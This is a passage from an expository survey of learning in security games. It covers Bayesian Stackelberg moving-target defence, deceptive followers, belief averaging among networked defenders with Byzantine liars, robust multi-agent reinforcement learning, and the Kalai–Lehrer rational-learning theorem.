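Some network administrators keep changing their software configuration so that an intruder's reconnaissance goes out of date, a practice called *moving target defence*. The cost of a change depends on the current configuration, so the best next configuration does too. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) models this as a stochastic game with a Bayesian Stackelberg game in each state.

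Their algorithm, BSS-Q, keeps one table of the defender's long-run values against each attacker type $i$ and another table of that type's own values. In each step, it draws a type from an assumed distribution for the current state $s$ and selects actions $d$ for the defender and $a$ for the attacker, mostly from their current strategies. After the rewards and the next state $s'$ arrive, it updates both tables:

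$$Q^{D,i}(s,d,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^{D,i}(s,d,a) + \alpha\left[r^D + \gamma V^D(s')\right],$$

$$Q^{A_i}(s,d,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^{A_i}(s,d,a) + \alpha\left[r^{A_i} + \gamma V^{A_i}(s')\right].$$

The algorithm then solves a Bayesian Stackelberg game whose payoffs are the Q-values in state $s$. The solution gives new strategies for $s$ and new values $V^D(s)$ and $V^{A_i}(s)$, which replace the maximum Q-value used in ordinary Q-learning.

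The attackers are simulated, and the simulator reports their rewards. Sengupta and Kambhampati argue that a defender could never observe enough real attacks to learn this way. BSS-Q can therefore prepare a defence against attackers whose aims the designer has assumed, but it doesn't infer a real attacker's aims. It also keeps the distribution of attacker types fixed, although the paper recommends Bayesian updating if the defender meets real attackers.

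The paper states that BSS-Q converges to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, but its proof has a gap. The proof treats an attacker's value in the next state as a maximum over the defender's strategies, even though the defender would choose the strategy that is best for itself. A tiny change in the Q-values can switch that choice and make the attacker's value jump, so it doesn't follow that the errors shrink.

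In the main experiment, a web application had four configurations, combining Python or PHP with MySQL or PostgreSQL. The three attacker types were a database hacker with 269 possible attacks, a mainstream hacker with 48 and an unskilled "script kiddie" with 34. The attacks came from a public database of vulnerabilities. Every attacker knew the defender's mixed strategy. Over six trials with a discount factor of 0.8, BSS-Q earned more than uniformly random switching in all four states. In two states, it also beat two stronger baselines and came close to zero, the highest reward possible.

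One of these baselines, the previous best strategy for this problem, ignores the current configuration and uses only two of the four. The other, Bayesian EXP-Q, learns without modelling the attacker's response. It matched BSS-Q in the other two states, but elsewhere it could fall into a cycle because each time it moved toward a promising configuration, the attacker switched to an attack that worked there. Trials averaged 151 seconds for BSS-Q and 225 seconds for Bayesian EXP-Q.

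Another baseline, *Bayesian Nash Q-learning*, could not be included in the comparison because it needed more than an hour. *Dynamic IDS Configuration in the Presence of Intruder Type Uncertainty* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2015) introduced this algorithm, which had already combined inference about types with Q-learning, for intrusion detection. No single detection method catches every intrusion, and running them all may take too many resources, so the administrator has to choose among them without knowing what kind of intruder is present. The algorithm uses a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, whereas BSS-Q uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, and it updates its belief about the intruder's type by Bayes' rule after each interaction.

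Sengupta and Kambhampati's second experiment, on placing detection systems in a cloud network, had only one attacker type, so they could use ordinary Nash Q-learning. Over ten trials of 100 episodes, Nash Q-learning did slightly worse than BSS-Q in one of three states and about equally well in the other two. They attribute the difference to the game's several Nash equilibria, which can lead Nash Q-learning away from the best path.

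### Payments that reveal preferences

A player's choices reveal more if someone can change their payoffs. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) studies a mediator who knows the rules of a game but not the players' payoffs, and who can pay players for choosing particular actions. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. An action's *gap* is how far its payoff falls below that of the player's best action, so a payment larger than the gap makes the action the best one.

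The players learn by trial and error, so the mediator must offer each payment for many rounds. If the payment is close to the gap, the player is almost indifferent and the mediator learns little from its choices. The mediator therefore tests two payments, one on each side of the midpoint of the gap's possible range, far enough apart that the player's response to at least one must be clear. It presents each test as a new context, and the method assumes that players learn afresh in each context, without carrying over habits from earlier payments.

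Suppose an action's gap is 0.6 and the player's regret over $N$ rounds is at most $\sqrt N$. The mediator initially knows only that the gap is between 0 and 1, and it offers payments of 0.25 and then 0.75 for using the action, for 256 rounds each. With a payment of 0.25, the player still loses 0.35 each time it uses the action, so it can do so at most 45 times without exceeding a regret of 16. The mediator treats use in up to a quarter of the rounds as a refusal and concludes that the gap is at least 0.17, allowing for error. The payment of 0.75 is only 0.15 above the gap, so that test may be inconclusive. Each pair of tests cuts the range by at least a sixth, and learning all the gaps to within $\varepsilon$ takes a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

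With several players, the mediator also pays the others 2 for sticking to chosen actions, which outweighs any difference in their payoffs. It must repeat this for every combination of actions, so the cost grows quickly with the number of players. Once it knows the payoff differences, it can steer play toward its preferred equilibrium by recommending actions and paying players to follow them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the shortfall from that equilibrium's value shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds, and the bound on the average payment shrinks as $T^{-1/8}$. Halving the payment bound therefore takes about 256 times as many rounds.

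*Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (2025) applies a similar idea to a leader who offers the follower a payoff for switching actions. A defender would seldom pay an attacker openly, but it could vary the value of the bait on a decoy server. In both papers, the players respond to what they are offered and don't try to mislead whoever is studying them. An attacker who turned down worthwhile bait in every round to hide its preferences would have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which Yorulmaz and Başar rule out by assumption.

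### Attackers who answer falsely

An attacker who knows that the defender is learning may gain by lying. In the two-site game, if an attacker who values the sites equally responds honestly, the defender settles just above $p = 1/2$, and the attacker gains 1/2 per round by striking B. If it instead acts as though $a$ were slightly less than 2, the defender moves to about 2/3, and strikes on B gain 2/3. The attacker with $a=4$ also does best by pretending that $a$ is close to 2, which raises its gain from 0.8 to 4/3. In both cases, the defender loses 4/3, the same amount it would have lost by playing minimax from the start without learning.

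*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proves that in any finite game, the follower can efficiently compute fake payoffs that bring it as close as it likes to the best result deception can achieve. The paper also shows that the damage is limited, because the leader can always play its minimax strategy and no fake payoffs can persuade it to adopt a commitment that looks worse. A leader who ignores the follower's payoffs and learns only from its own rewards is also vulnerable. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) shows that a follower who knows those rewards can fix its responses in advance so that the leader learns to prefer the action the follower wants.

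One way for the defender to discourage deception is to learn slowly. At $p=0.6$, the attacker who values the sites equally gains 0.6 from striking B but only 0.4 from striking A, so it loses 0.2 by striking A to mislead the defender. Suppose that this deception would raise its later gains from 1/2 to 2/3 per round, and that its discount factor is 0.9. If the defender reacts in the next round, the extra gains are worth 1.5, well above the 0.2 loss. If the defender waits 21 rounds before using what it saw, they are worth only 0.18, which is less than the loss.

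Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turn this into a general method. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the leader delays its use of each response by $D$ rounds, a follower with discount factor $\gamma$ will never give up more than

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

in a round to mislead it. Small lies remain possible. At $p = 0.51$, the same attacker can strike A at a cost of only 0.02, so responses near a threshold are unreliable, and the learning algorithm has to tolerate errors there. For security games with $n$ targets, Haghtalab and colleagues give such an algorithm, with a regret of order $n\left(\log T + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$, apart from further logarithms.

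This protection depends on the attacker's impatience. To keep $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the defender must wait 66 rounds if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 917 if it is 0.99. A state-backed group that plans to stay for years may be too patient for any practical delay to work.

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, place no limit on the follower's patience and limit the total amount of manipulation instead. Their leader announces how it will learn the follower's private type, and the follower may then deviate from its best responses as long as its expected squared deviations, suitably scaled, add up to no more than a budget $C_T$. The leader's worst-case regret under the best learning rule is of order

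$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T, T\}\}.$$

If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, so does the regret, whatever the learning rule. The proof shows that better inference doesn't solve the problem, because a leader who can tell two similar types apart will treat them differently, which gives one type a reason to imitate the other. When Güçlü and colleagues gave the leader a biased learning rule, a small amount of manipulation partly cancelled the bias and reduced the leader's regret, although larger amounts increased it.

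The defender can also make lying unattractive. In an example from *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a patrol protects one of two conservation areas from a poacher. The poacher is equally likely to be type A, who especially wants the wildlife in area 1, or type B, who values both areas equally. Against a known type A, the patrol should guard area 1 three-quarters of the time, which earns it 0.5 and the poacher nothing. Against a known type B, it should guard each area half the time, which earns it 0. A type A poacher who imitates type B therefore finds area 1 guarded only half the time, gains 1 by attacking it, and reduces the patrol's payoff to 0.

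The patrol can solve this by guarding area 1 slightly more than half the time against poachers who appear to be type B, so that a real type B prefers area 2. To keep passing as type B, type A would also have to attack area 2, where it loses 1/3 on average, so it does better not to pretend. The patrol gives up 0.005 against type B but earns about 0.25 on average over the two types, while the best single strategy for both earns 0. But with many types, even approximating the best policy of this kind is computationally intractable in general.

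Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants from what it does, and usually assumes that the agent isn't hiding anything. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption and models a zero-sum game in which the attacker knows its own intent and the defender knows only the prior over possible intents. The defender can't apply Bayes' rule to the attacker's actions without knowing the attacker's strategy, which is also why posterior sampling failed against informed opponents. The defender instead solves an auxiliary game in which the attacker chooses its intent and receives a bonus that depends on the choice. It keeps one number for each possible intent and updates these numbers from the actions and states it observes, so it can play an equilibrium strategy without assuming how the attacker hides its intent.

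Zhang and colleagues tested an approximate version on simulated networks with 8 to 64 states, where an intruder worked through a chain of exploits while the defender chose which ones to block. Attackers earned less on average against this defender than against one that had inferred the payoffs beforehand from examples of equilibrium play. The researchers think this is because an attacker eventually has to stop deceiving the defender and pursue its real goal.

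Deception can defeat learning, but it is less clear how often it does so in practice. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) examines average cases instead of worst cases and finds that an uninformed leader can learn effectively against a fully informed follower in most games.

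## Sharing beliefs across a network when some members may lie

Defenders who face the same unknown payoffs can learn from one another. Suppose three ports each guard a pair of sites like A and B, and a strike on A when it is unguarded has the same chance of doing damage at all three. Each port sees only its own losses, and no platform collects the data and announces a shared belief. A port therefore has to learn from its neighbours, either by watching what they do or by asking what they believe.

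### Working out what the neighbours know

Eksin, Molavi and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Quadratic Network Game Filters*, work out what fully Bayesian agents should do if they can only watch. Each agent starts with one private signal $x_i = \theta + \varepsilon_i$, where $\theta$ is an unknown number that affects everyone's payoff and $\varepsilon_i$ is normally distributed noise. The agents then play the same game repeatedly and see their neighbours' actions after each round. Agent $i$'s payoff is

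$$u_i = -\tfrac12 a_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\beta_{ij}\,a_i a_j + \delta\, a_i\theta.$$

For the ports, $\theta$ could be the size of a smuggling threat and $a_i$ port $i$'s spending on patrols. This spending is worth more when the threat is larger. If $\beta_{ij}$ is positive, it is also worth more when port $j$ spends more, perhaps because patrols there drive smugglers to port $i$. A negative $\beta_{ij}$ suits rivals such as the firms in a Cournot market, one of the paper's two applications.

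The payoff is quadratic, so the best response is linear in what the agent expects:

$$a_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\beta_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}_i[a_j] + \delta\,\mathbb{E}_i[\theta].$$

To use this formula, port 1 has to predict what port 2 will spend, which leads to the kind of regress Harsanyi described. Eksin and colleagues avoid this regress by noting that nobody randomizes, so the private signals determine the whole course of the game. An agent therefore needs only a belief about the full list of everyone's signals. From that belief, it can calculate what each of the other agents has seen, now expects and will do.

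In general, such a belief soon becomes too complicated to compute. It stays manageable when the signals are normally distributed, because every action is then a weighted sum of signals. An agent that sees such a sum and updates by Bayes' rule still has a normal belief, which its means and covariances describe completely. The covariances don't depend on the signals' actual values, so every agent can work out in advance how much weight every other agent will give to each piece of information.

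Suppose port 2 can see ports 1 and 3, which can't see each other. The signals are equally accurate, nobody has other information about $\theta$, $\delta$ is 1, and every $\beta_{ij}$ is 1/4.

| | Port 1 | Port 2 | Port 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private signal | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Spending in round 1 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Spending in round 2 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Spending in round 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In round 1 each port spends twice its signal, so its neighbours can work out what the signal was. In round 2 port 1 spends 0.8 times its own signal plus 1.2 times port 2's. The two signals are equally accurate, but port 1 gives port 2's more weight because it knows that port 3 has also seen it and will respond to it. Port 2 now knows all three signals and spends 7.6. Port 1 subtracts the parts due to the two signals it already knows and finds that port 3's signal was 7. From round 3 on, all three ports act on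 the average signal of 4. If port 1 had treated port 2's round 2 spending as entirely new evidence, it would have counted its own signal twice.

Eksin and colleagues prove that the beliefs stay normally distributed from round to round. They also prove that if an equilibrium in weighted sums exists, its weights solve a system of $N^2$ linear equations for $N$ agents. The system has nine equations for three ports and 10,000 for a hundred. Every agent must know the whole network, the accuracy of everyone's signal and the strategies the others use. The agents consider only the current round.

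### Averaging beliefs

In a much cheaper method, each agent updates on its own data by Bayes' rule and then averages the result with its neighbours' beliefs. It doesn't try to work out where those beliefs came from. Huang, Lei and Hong (2023), in *Distributed Non-Bayesian Learning for Games with Incomplete Information*, apply this method to games with an unknown payoff parameter $s$. In round $t$, agent $i$ has belief $\mu_{t,i}$, sees its own payoff $y_{t,i}$ and computes

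$$b_{t,i}(s) \propto f_i(y_{t,i} \mid x_t, s)^{\alpha_t}\,\mu_{t,i}(s), \qquad \mu_{t+1,i}(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\log b_{t,j}(s)\Big).$$

The first formula is Bayes' rule, except that the exponent $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of the evidence. The second averages the logarithms of the agents' beliefs, with weight $w_{ij}$ on agent $j$'s. Each agent then moves its strategy a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the way toward a best response under its new belief.

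Suppose the three ports can all talk to one another, weight all beliefs equally and start at even odds, with $\alpha_t$ set to 1. A's value is actually low. In the first round, ports 1 and 2 each see a harmless unguarded strike on A, which lowers their odds for the high value to 1/4. Port 3 sees nothing useful, so its odds stay at 1. Averaging the logarithms gives each port odds of

$$\left(\tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 \times 1\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.40,$$

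or a probability of 0.28. A single observer with the same data would have odds of 1/16 and a probability of 0.06. Averaging gives the group's evidence only a third of its proper weight because the three weights sum to one. Three equally well-informed ports therefore learn no faster on average than one port alone, although their beliefs depend less on luck. The main beneficiary is a port that would otherwise see no evidence.

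Huang and colleagues prove that the beliefs converge to a common belief, that strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium under it, and that the common belief eventually puts all its weight on the true parameter. Their proof requires $\alpha_t$ to shrink, which can make learning extremely slow. If A's value is low and all the ports use their minimax strategies, the odds against the high value grow a thousandfold in about 19 rounds under ordinary Bayesian updating. The same growth takes about 220 rounds with $\alpha_t = t^{-0.6}$ and about 200 million with $\alpha_t = 1/t$.

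The proof also requires a connected network, in which messages can travel between any two agents through intermediaries. The weights each agent gives must sum to one, and so must the weights it receives, so that every agent's data count equally. For every wrong parameter, at least one agent must be able to tell it from the true one using its own payoffs, whatever strategies the agents are using.

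That last condition excludes the two-site game. All three ports could settle on guarding A in that game, and exchanging beliefs can't supply evidence that none of them has. The theorem therefore guarantees learning only in games where the agents' choices can't cut off their data.

### Who sets the pace

Most research on belief averaging leaves out the game and gives each agent signals from a fixed distribution. It usually assumes that information can travel from every agent to every other and that, for each wrong hypothesis, at least one agent can detect that it is wrong. *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning* (Mitra, Richards and Sundaram, 2019) shows that a weaker condition is enough. Any group of connected agents that receives no information from outside must be able to identify the truth by itself. When the agents' signals are independent, every learning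 rule needs this condition.

How quickly agents rule out a wrong hypothesis depends heavily on how they average their beliefs. Suppose there are two hypotheses, and one agent gives the wrong one a probability of one in a million while another, who has no evidence, gives it 0.5. The arithmetic mean is 0.25, so the uninformed agent prevents the group from ruling it out. If the averaged probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the geometric mean, which averages logarithms, gives about 0.001. The harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, gives about 0.000003 after the same rescaling.

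*Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) proves that agents still learn the truth with probability 1 if they use any mixture of these rules, even if they change rules over time. Agents can also rely more on themselves over time, as long as the weight they give their neighbours shrinks more slowly than $1/t$. An agent that stops listening too early also harms those who listen to it, because it no longer passes on what others have learned.

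Their bounds on learning speed depend heavily on the averaging rule when that weight gradually falls to zero. If everyone uses the arithmetic average, the network eliminates a wrong hypothesis no faster than its least informed member would alone. One member with no evidence therefore makes everyone's learning slower than exponential. If everyone uses the harmonic mean, the whole network learns at least as fast as its best-informed member would alone. With fixed weights, the geometric mean gives a speed between these two, equal to a weighted average of the members' individual speeds.

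No rule in the family can learn faster than a hypothetical agent who receives the most informative signal in the network every round. If A's value is low and the three ports use their minimax strategies, that agent gains an average of 1.01 in log odds per round, compared with 0.37 for one port alone and 1.11 for an observer with all three ports' data.

### What one false belief does

Now suppose port 3 is dishonest. In the first round it reports odds of a million to one that A's value is high, while the two honest ports have odds of 1/4. Averaging the logarithms gives

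$$\left(\tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 \times 10^6\right)^{1/3} \approx 40,$$

so the honest ports' probability for the high value rises to 0.975, although both have just seen evidence against it.

A less extreme lie can also mislead the honest ports. Suppose port 3 reports odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the wrong value in every round. Evidence moves each honest port's log odds toward the truth by an average of 0.37 per round, but averaging pulls them back toward port 3's report. The two effects balance when the honest ports have odds of about 2 to 1 in favour of the wrong value. They stay near those odds however much evidence arrives, because port 3 never changes its report and they keep averaging it in.

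Exact inference is no safer. If port 2 in the spending example spends 8.6 in round 2 instead of 7.6, port 1 concludes that port 3's signal was 8.9, when it was actually 7. Port 3 concludes that port 1's signal was 3.9, when it was actually 2. Both ports apply Bayes' rule correctly but make these errors because they assume that nobody deviates from equilibrium.

The rules that learn fastest are also vulnerable to liars. Mitra and colleagues propose a *min-rule*, under which each agent takes the lowest probability that it or any neighbour gives to each hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. Every agent then learns at least as fast as the best-informed agent in the network. But a single liar who gives the true hypothesis a probability near zero can make every other agent abandon that hypothesis.

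### Discarding extreme reports

A *Byzantine agent* is a member of a network that may send or do anything, whether through fault or malice. Researchers usually assume the worst case, in which these agents know the truth and the algorithm, work together, and tell different neighbours different things. The honest agents don't know who the Byzantine agents are, only that there are at most $f$ of them.

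Su and Vaidya (2016), in *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, modify log averaging to deal with them. For each pair of hypotheses, an honest agent proceeds as follows:

1. It collects its neighbours' log odds and sorts them.
2. It discards the $f$ highest and the $f$ lowest.
3. It averages the rest with its own log odds.
4. It adds the evidence from all the signals it has received since the beginning.

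A false report that survives the second step must equal an honest report or fall between two of them, so it can't move the average outside the range of the honest reports.

The last step helps the proof but distorts the beliefs. The agent adds its first signal again in every later round, so after ten rounds it has counted that signal ten times. A port that used this rule alone and saw one harmless strike, followed by nine rounds with no information, would reach odds of about a million to one against the high value, when the correct odds are 4 to 1. The agent still identifies the true hypothesis in the long run, but its odds are a poor guide to whether a port should keep exploring.

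Mitra and colleagues make their min-rule robust in a similar way. Each agent keeps a *local* belief based only on its own data and a second belief that it shares. To update the shared belief, an agent with at least $2f+1$ neighbours drops its neighbours' $f$ highest and $f$ lowest probabilities for each hypothesis. It then takes the minimum of the remaining probabilities and its own local belief, and rescales. An agent with fewer neighbours uses only its local belief.

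Suppose a fourth port joins the network, all four can talk to one another, and $f$ is 1. Port 4 has seen no evidence, and its neighbours report probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.999 that A's value is high. It keeps the middle report of 0.3 for the high value and, by the same procedure, 0.7 for the low value. It then takes the smaller of each number and its own 0.5, which gives 0.3 for high and 0.5 for low. These rescale to 0.375 and 0.625, so port 4 still moves toward the truth despite the false report of 0.999.

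With only three ports, neither method can tolerate a liar. Each port has two neighbours, so under Mitra and colleagues' rule it uses only its own data. Su and Vaidya's method fails because a port that discards the higher and the lower of two reports has none left. If ports 2 and 3 contradict each other, port 1 can't tell which one is lying.

The network also needs enough informed members. Mitra and colleagues require that any set of agents who can't distinguish two hypotheses from their own data include at least one agent with $2f+1$ neighbours outside the set. To tolerate one liar ($f=1$), at least three members must therefore be able to tell the hypotheses apart, and one of those three may be the liar. A computer can check this condition quickly. But in a game, whether an agent is informed depends on how the agents play, so a group of four needs at least three ports that sometimes leave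 A open.

Robustness also lowers the guaranteed speed of learning. Without liars, the min-rule guarantees learning at the pace of the best-informed agent. The robust version guarantees only the pace of the least informed honest agent among those who can tell the hypotheses apart.

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two further weaknesses of discarding outliers in systems where agents average the parameters of their learned models. Each agent discards different messages, so the weights that agents receive no longer sum to one, as Huang and colleagues also need them to. A false message inside the accepted range also still biases the result. In the paper's method, every agent instead forwards its neighbours' messages, so that each message arrives by several routes and the receiver can compare the copies. This works against an attacker who can corrupt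 a limited number of links, but it gives less protection against a member who tells everyone the same lie, because all the copies then agree.

### Teammates who may be compromised

A compromised member can also do damage through its actions, which filtering messages doesn't prevent. A patrol that abandons its post leaves a site open, whatever its colleagues believe. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a problem of unknown types in Harsanyi's sense. At the start of each episode, every agent becomes either honest or compromised at random. An adversary then chooses all the actions of any compromised agents to minimize the team's reward. The honest agents don't know the other agents' types and see only part of what happens.

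Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of equilibrium. In an *ex ante* equilibrium, the team maximizes its worst-case reward averaged over the prior probabilities of the types. In an *ex interim* equilibrium, each agent updates its belief about the types by Bayes' rule and maximizes its expected worst-case reward under the current belief:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big].$$

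Here $\theta$ is the list of types, $H$ is the history an agent has seen, $\pi$ is the team's policy, $\hat\pi$ is the adversary's, and $V_\theta(s)$ is the team's long-run reward from state $s$.

Suppose two patrols protect sites A and B, and $v$ is 4. If patrol 1 always guards A and trusts patrol 2 to cover B, it loses nothing when patrol 2 is honest, but 2 per round when patrol 2 is compromised and leaves B open. The minimax strategy for a lone defender loses at most 4/3 per round in either case. Trusting patrol 2 is therefore better if the probability that it is compromised is below 2/3.

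The prior probability that patrol 1's partner is compromised is 0.1, so a team that relied only on the prior would always trust the partner. Suppose an honest patrol misses 5% of its radio checks and a compromised one misses half. One missed check raises the probability to 0.53 and a second raises it to 0.92, so after the second, patrol 1 should stop relying on its partner.

Li and colleagues prove that both kinds of equilibrium exist in finite games if agents may randomize. They also prove that, as time passes, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante policy against the worst adversary. Their argument is that beliefs converge to the true types. Beliefs would not converge if a compromised agent behaved exactly like an honest one, but such an agent would do no harm until it changed its behaviour.

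Li and colleagues' algorithm, EIR-MAPPO, trains several neural networks together in simulation. One network estimates from an agent's history which teammates are compromised, replacing exact Bayesian updating, which would require the agent to know its teammates' policies. Other networks choose the honest agents' actions given that belief, choose the adversary's actions, and estimate long-run rewards. The adversary learns faster than the team, and Li and colleagues prove that this process converges to an ex interim equilibrium under certain technical assumptions.

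EIR-MAPPO was tested in a small matrix game, a foraging game where four agents collect food on a grid, and a StarCraft II battle of four soldiers against three. In each test, the team's policy was frozen while an adversary was trained to control one member. EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward possible under attack in all three games and did about as well as a version that knew who was compromised. When nobody was compromised, it did about as well as MAPPO, the standard method it builds on.

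EIR-MAPPO's average reward was about 6% higher than the other methods' in the two simpler games and 25% higher in StarCraft. The averages cover several kinds of disturbance, including random teammates, noisy observations and adversaries that had trained against other algorithms. At most one agent was compromised in each episode.

EIR-MAPPO withstood noisy observations although it had trained only against compromised actions. But *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which reports more than 82,620 experiments with 13 kinds of disturbance, later found that robustness to one kind often doesn't carry over to another. For example, a team that copes with noise in everyone's actions may fail when a single agent's observations are noisy. Ordinary training choices also had a large effect on robustness. The standard practice of sharing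 one network's parameters among agents could make a team less robust, while stopping training early consistently helped.

Another limitation is the assumption that types never change during an episode. *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) criticizes earlier Bayesian work on robust teams for this assumption and studies traders who must infer shifting market conditions. If patrol 1 assumes that patrol 2's type is fixed, a long run of answered radio checks would make it slow to notice that patrol 2 had since been compromised. Moving beliefs partway back to the prior, which helps against changing opponents, would help here too.

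### Traitors who behave well

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) uses neither a prior over types nor training in simulation, so the team has to learn while it operates. In each step, a central planner assigns every member an action, but an unknown, fixed group of compromised members may secretly do something else. The planner observes only the actions it assigned, the reward and the next state.

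The team gains nothing by randomizing its plan if the compromised members see the chosen plan before they act, because they can then pick the most harmful response to it. If they don't see it, randomizing can be essential, as it is for a defender in the two-site game.

Sun and Wang measure performance by *security regret*. The benchmark is the best reward that any policy can guarantee against the compromised members, and the regret is the total gap between this benchmark and the reward each chosen policy guarantees. They prove that no algorithm can keep security regret low in every case. An example with two patrols, where patrol 2 is compromised, shows why. The planner can choose plan X or plan Y, and both earn 1 if patrol 2 cooperates. If it doesn't, one plan still earns 1 and the other earns 0, but the planner doesn't know which.

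Suppose patrol 2 cooperates in every round. The planner then always earns 1, and its records are the same whichever plan is fragile. Whatever rule the planner follows, there is a case in which it chooses the fragile plan at least half the time on average, so its security regret over $K$ rounds is at least $K/2$. The proof holds even if the planner knows that patrol 2 is compromised. Identifying the traitor, as the belief network of Li and colleagues tries to do, would therefore not be enough, because the planner also has to know how much damage the traitor could do.

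Sun and Wang also give an algorithm whose security regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is at most of order

$$H^2 S\sqrt{AK} + \mathbb{E}[D_K],$$

apart from logarithms, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. $D_K$ is the *response gap*, the total amount by which the compromised members did less damage than they could have. If they always do their worst, the gap is zero and the average regret per episode shrinks toward zero. The planner learns most reliably from traitors who attack as hard as they can from the start, and a traitor who waits can hide the team's weaknesses indefinitely.

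The algorithm needs a planning step for which nobody has found an efficient method. Its regret bound is also uninformative at first. Even with one state, one step per episode and four joint actions, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret for more than five million episodes.

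## When Bayesian players converge to equilibrium and when they cannot

In most of the opponent models described earlier, only one player forecasts the other. Suppose instead that the attacker and the defender of the two sites both forecast each other by Bayes' rule and both best respond for the rest of the game. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such players end up close to equilibrium if their priors satisfy one condition. Much of the later research is about whether adversaries can ever satisfy it.

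### From accurate forecasts to equilibrium

In Kalai and Lehrer's model, the players repeat a game forever, observe every action and discount future payoffs. Each player knows its own payoffs and is uncertain only about the opponent, so its prior is over opponent models. In the theorem of Wu and colleagues on shared beliefs, by contrast, the payoffs were unknown and everyone could see the strategies.

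The condition is a *grain of truth*: the prior must not rule out anything that can really happen in play. A player satisfies it if its prior gives the opponent's actual strategy some positive probability $w$, however small. Every history then has at least $w$ times as much probability under the player's forecasts as it has in reality, so the logarithm of the true probability divided by the forecast probability never exceeds $\log(1/w)$. The average of that logarithm is the sum, over all rounds, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the forecast. Therefore

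$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[D(\text{truth in round } t \,\|\, \text{forecast for round } t)\big] \;\le\; \log\frac{1}{w}.$$

An infinite sum of divergences can stay below a fixed limit only if the divergences shrink toward zero. If the defender initially gives the attacker's true strategy a probability of one in a thousand, the limit is 6.9. Forecasting a 60% chance of a strike on A when the true chance is 50% adds 0.02 to the sum, so the defender can make an error of that size in at most about 340 rounds on average.

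Blackwell and Dubins had proved a more general result in 1962, the *merging of opinions*. If a belief gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability in reality, its forecasts of the whole future converge to the true probabilities. This is a strong requirement because the events include infinitely long patterns. Suppose a defender starts with every value of $q$ equally likely and faces an attacker who strikes A exactly one-third of the time. The attacker's long-run frequency will be exactly 1/3, but a continuous prior gives that event probability zero. The defender therefore has no grain of truth, yet its forecast for the next round still converges to 1/3, so a grain of truth is enough for learning but not always necessary.

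The rest of the proof shows that accurate forecasts lead to near-equilibrium play. A player who best responds to a nearly correct forecast can gain very little by switching to the best response to the other players' actual strategies. Once all the forecasts are good enough, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, which is the definition of an *ε-Nash equilibrium*. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability 1 there is a time after which play is within $\varepsilon$ of the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium.

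### The path actually played

As in a self-confirming equilibrium, players may stay wrong about situations that never arise, so the theorem concerns only the path of play. Suppose two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperate because each expects a single defection to bring permanent retaliation. Both would actually forgive a defection at once, but they never learn this because neither defects. They forecast the path of play perfectly, yet their strategies are not an equilibrium, because either player would gain by defecting.

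Kalai and Lehrer deal with this by editing the strategies at histories that never occur. For histories in which one player deviates, they replace the other player's planned response with the one the deviator expected. The edited strategies form an approximate equilibrium and produce exactly the same play as the originals.

The theorem also concerns equilibria of the repeated game, not of a single round. The survey *Belief Learning* points out that patient players typically have a very large set of equilibrium paths, so in many games the theorem predicts little about what they will do. Matching pennies is an exception, since in its only equilibrium both players randomize evenly in every round. The theorem also cannot be strengthened from approximate to exact equilibrium, because Levy (2015) showed in *Limits to Rational Learning* that play can remain far from the play of every exact equilibrium.

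### Nachbar's conflict

A grain of truth is easy to ensure when one player faces a fixed opponent. When both players are Bayesian, each plays a best response to its own prior, and the other's prior must give that strategy positive probability. Kalai and Lehrer gave an example where this works, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some round, defect from then on, and punish any earlier defection by defecting forever. A player who expects its opponent to start defecting in round 20 does best by starting in round 19, which is also one of the strategies considered.

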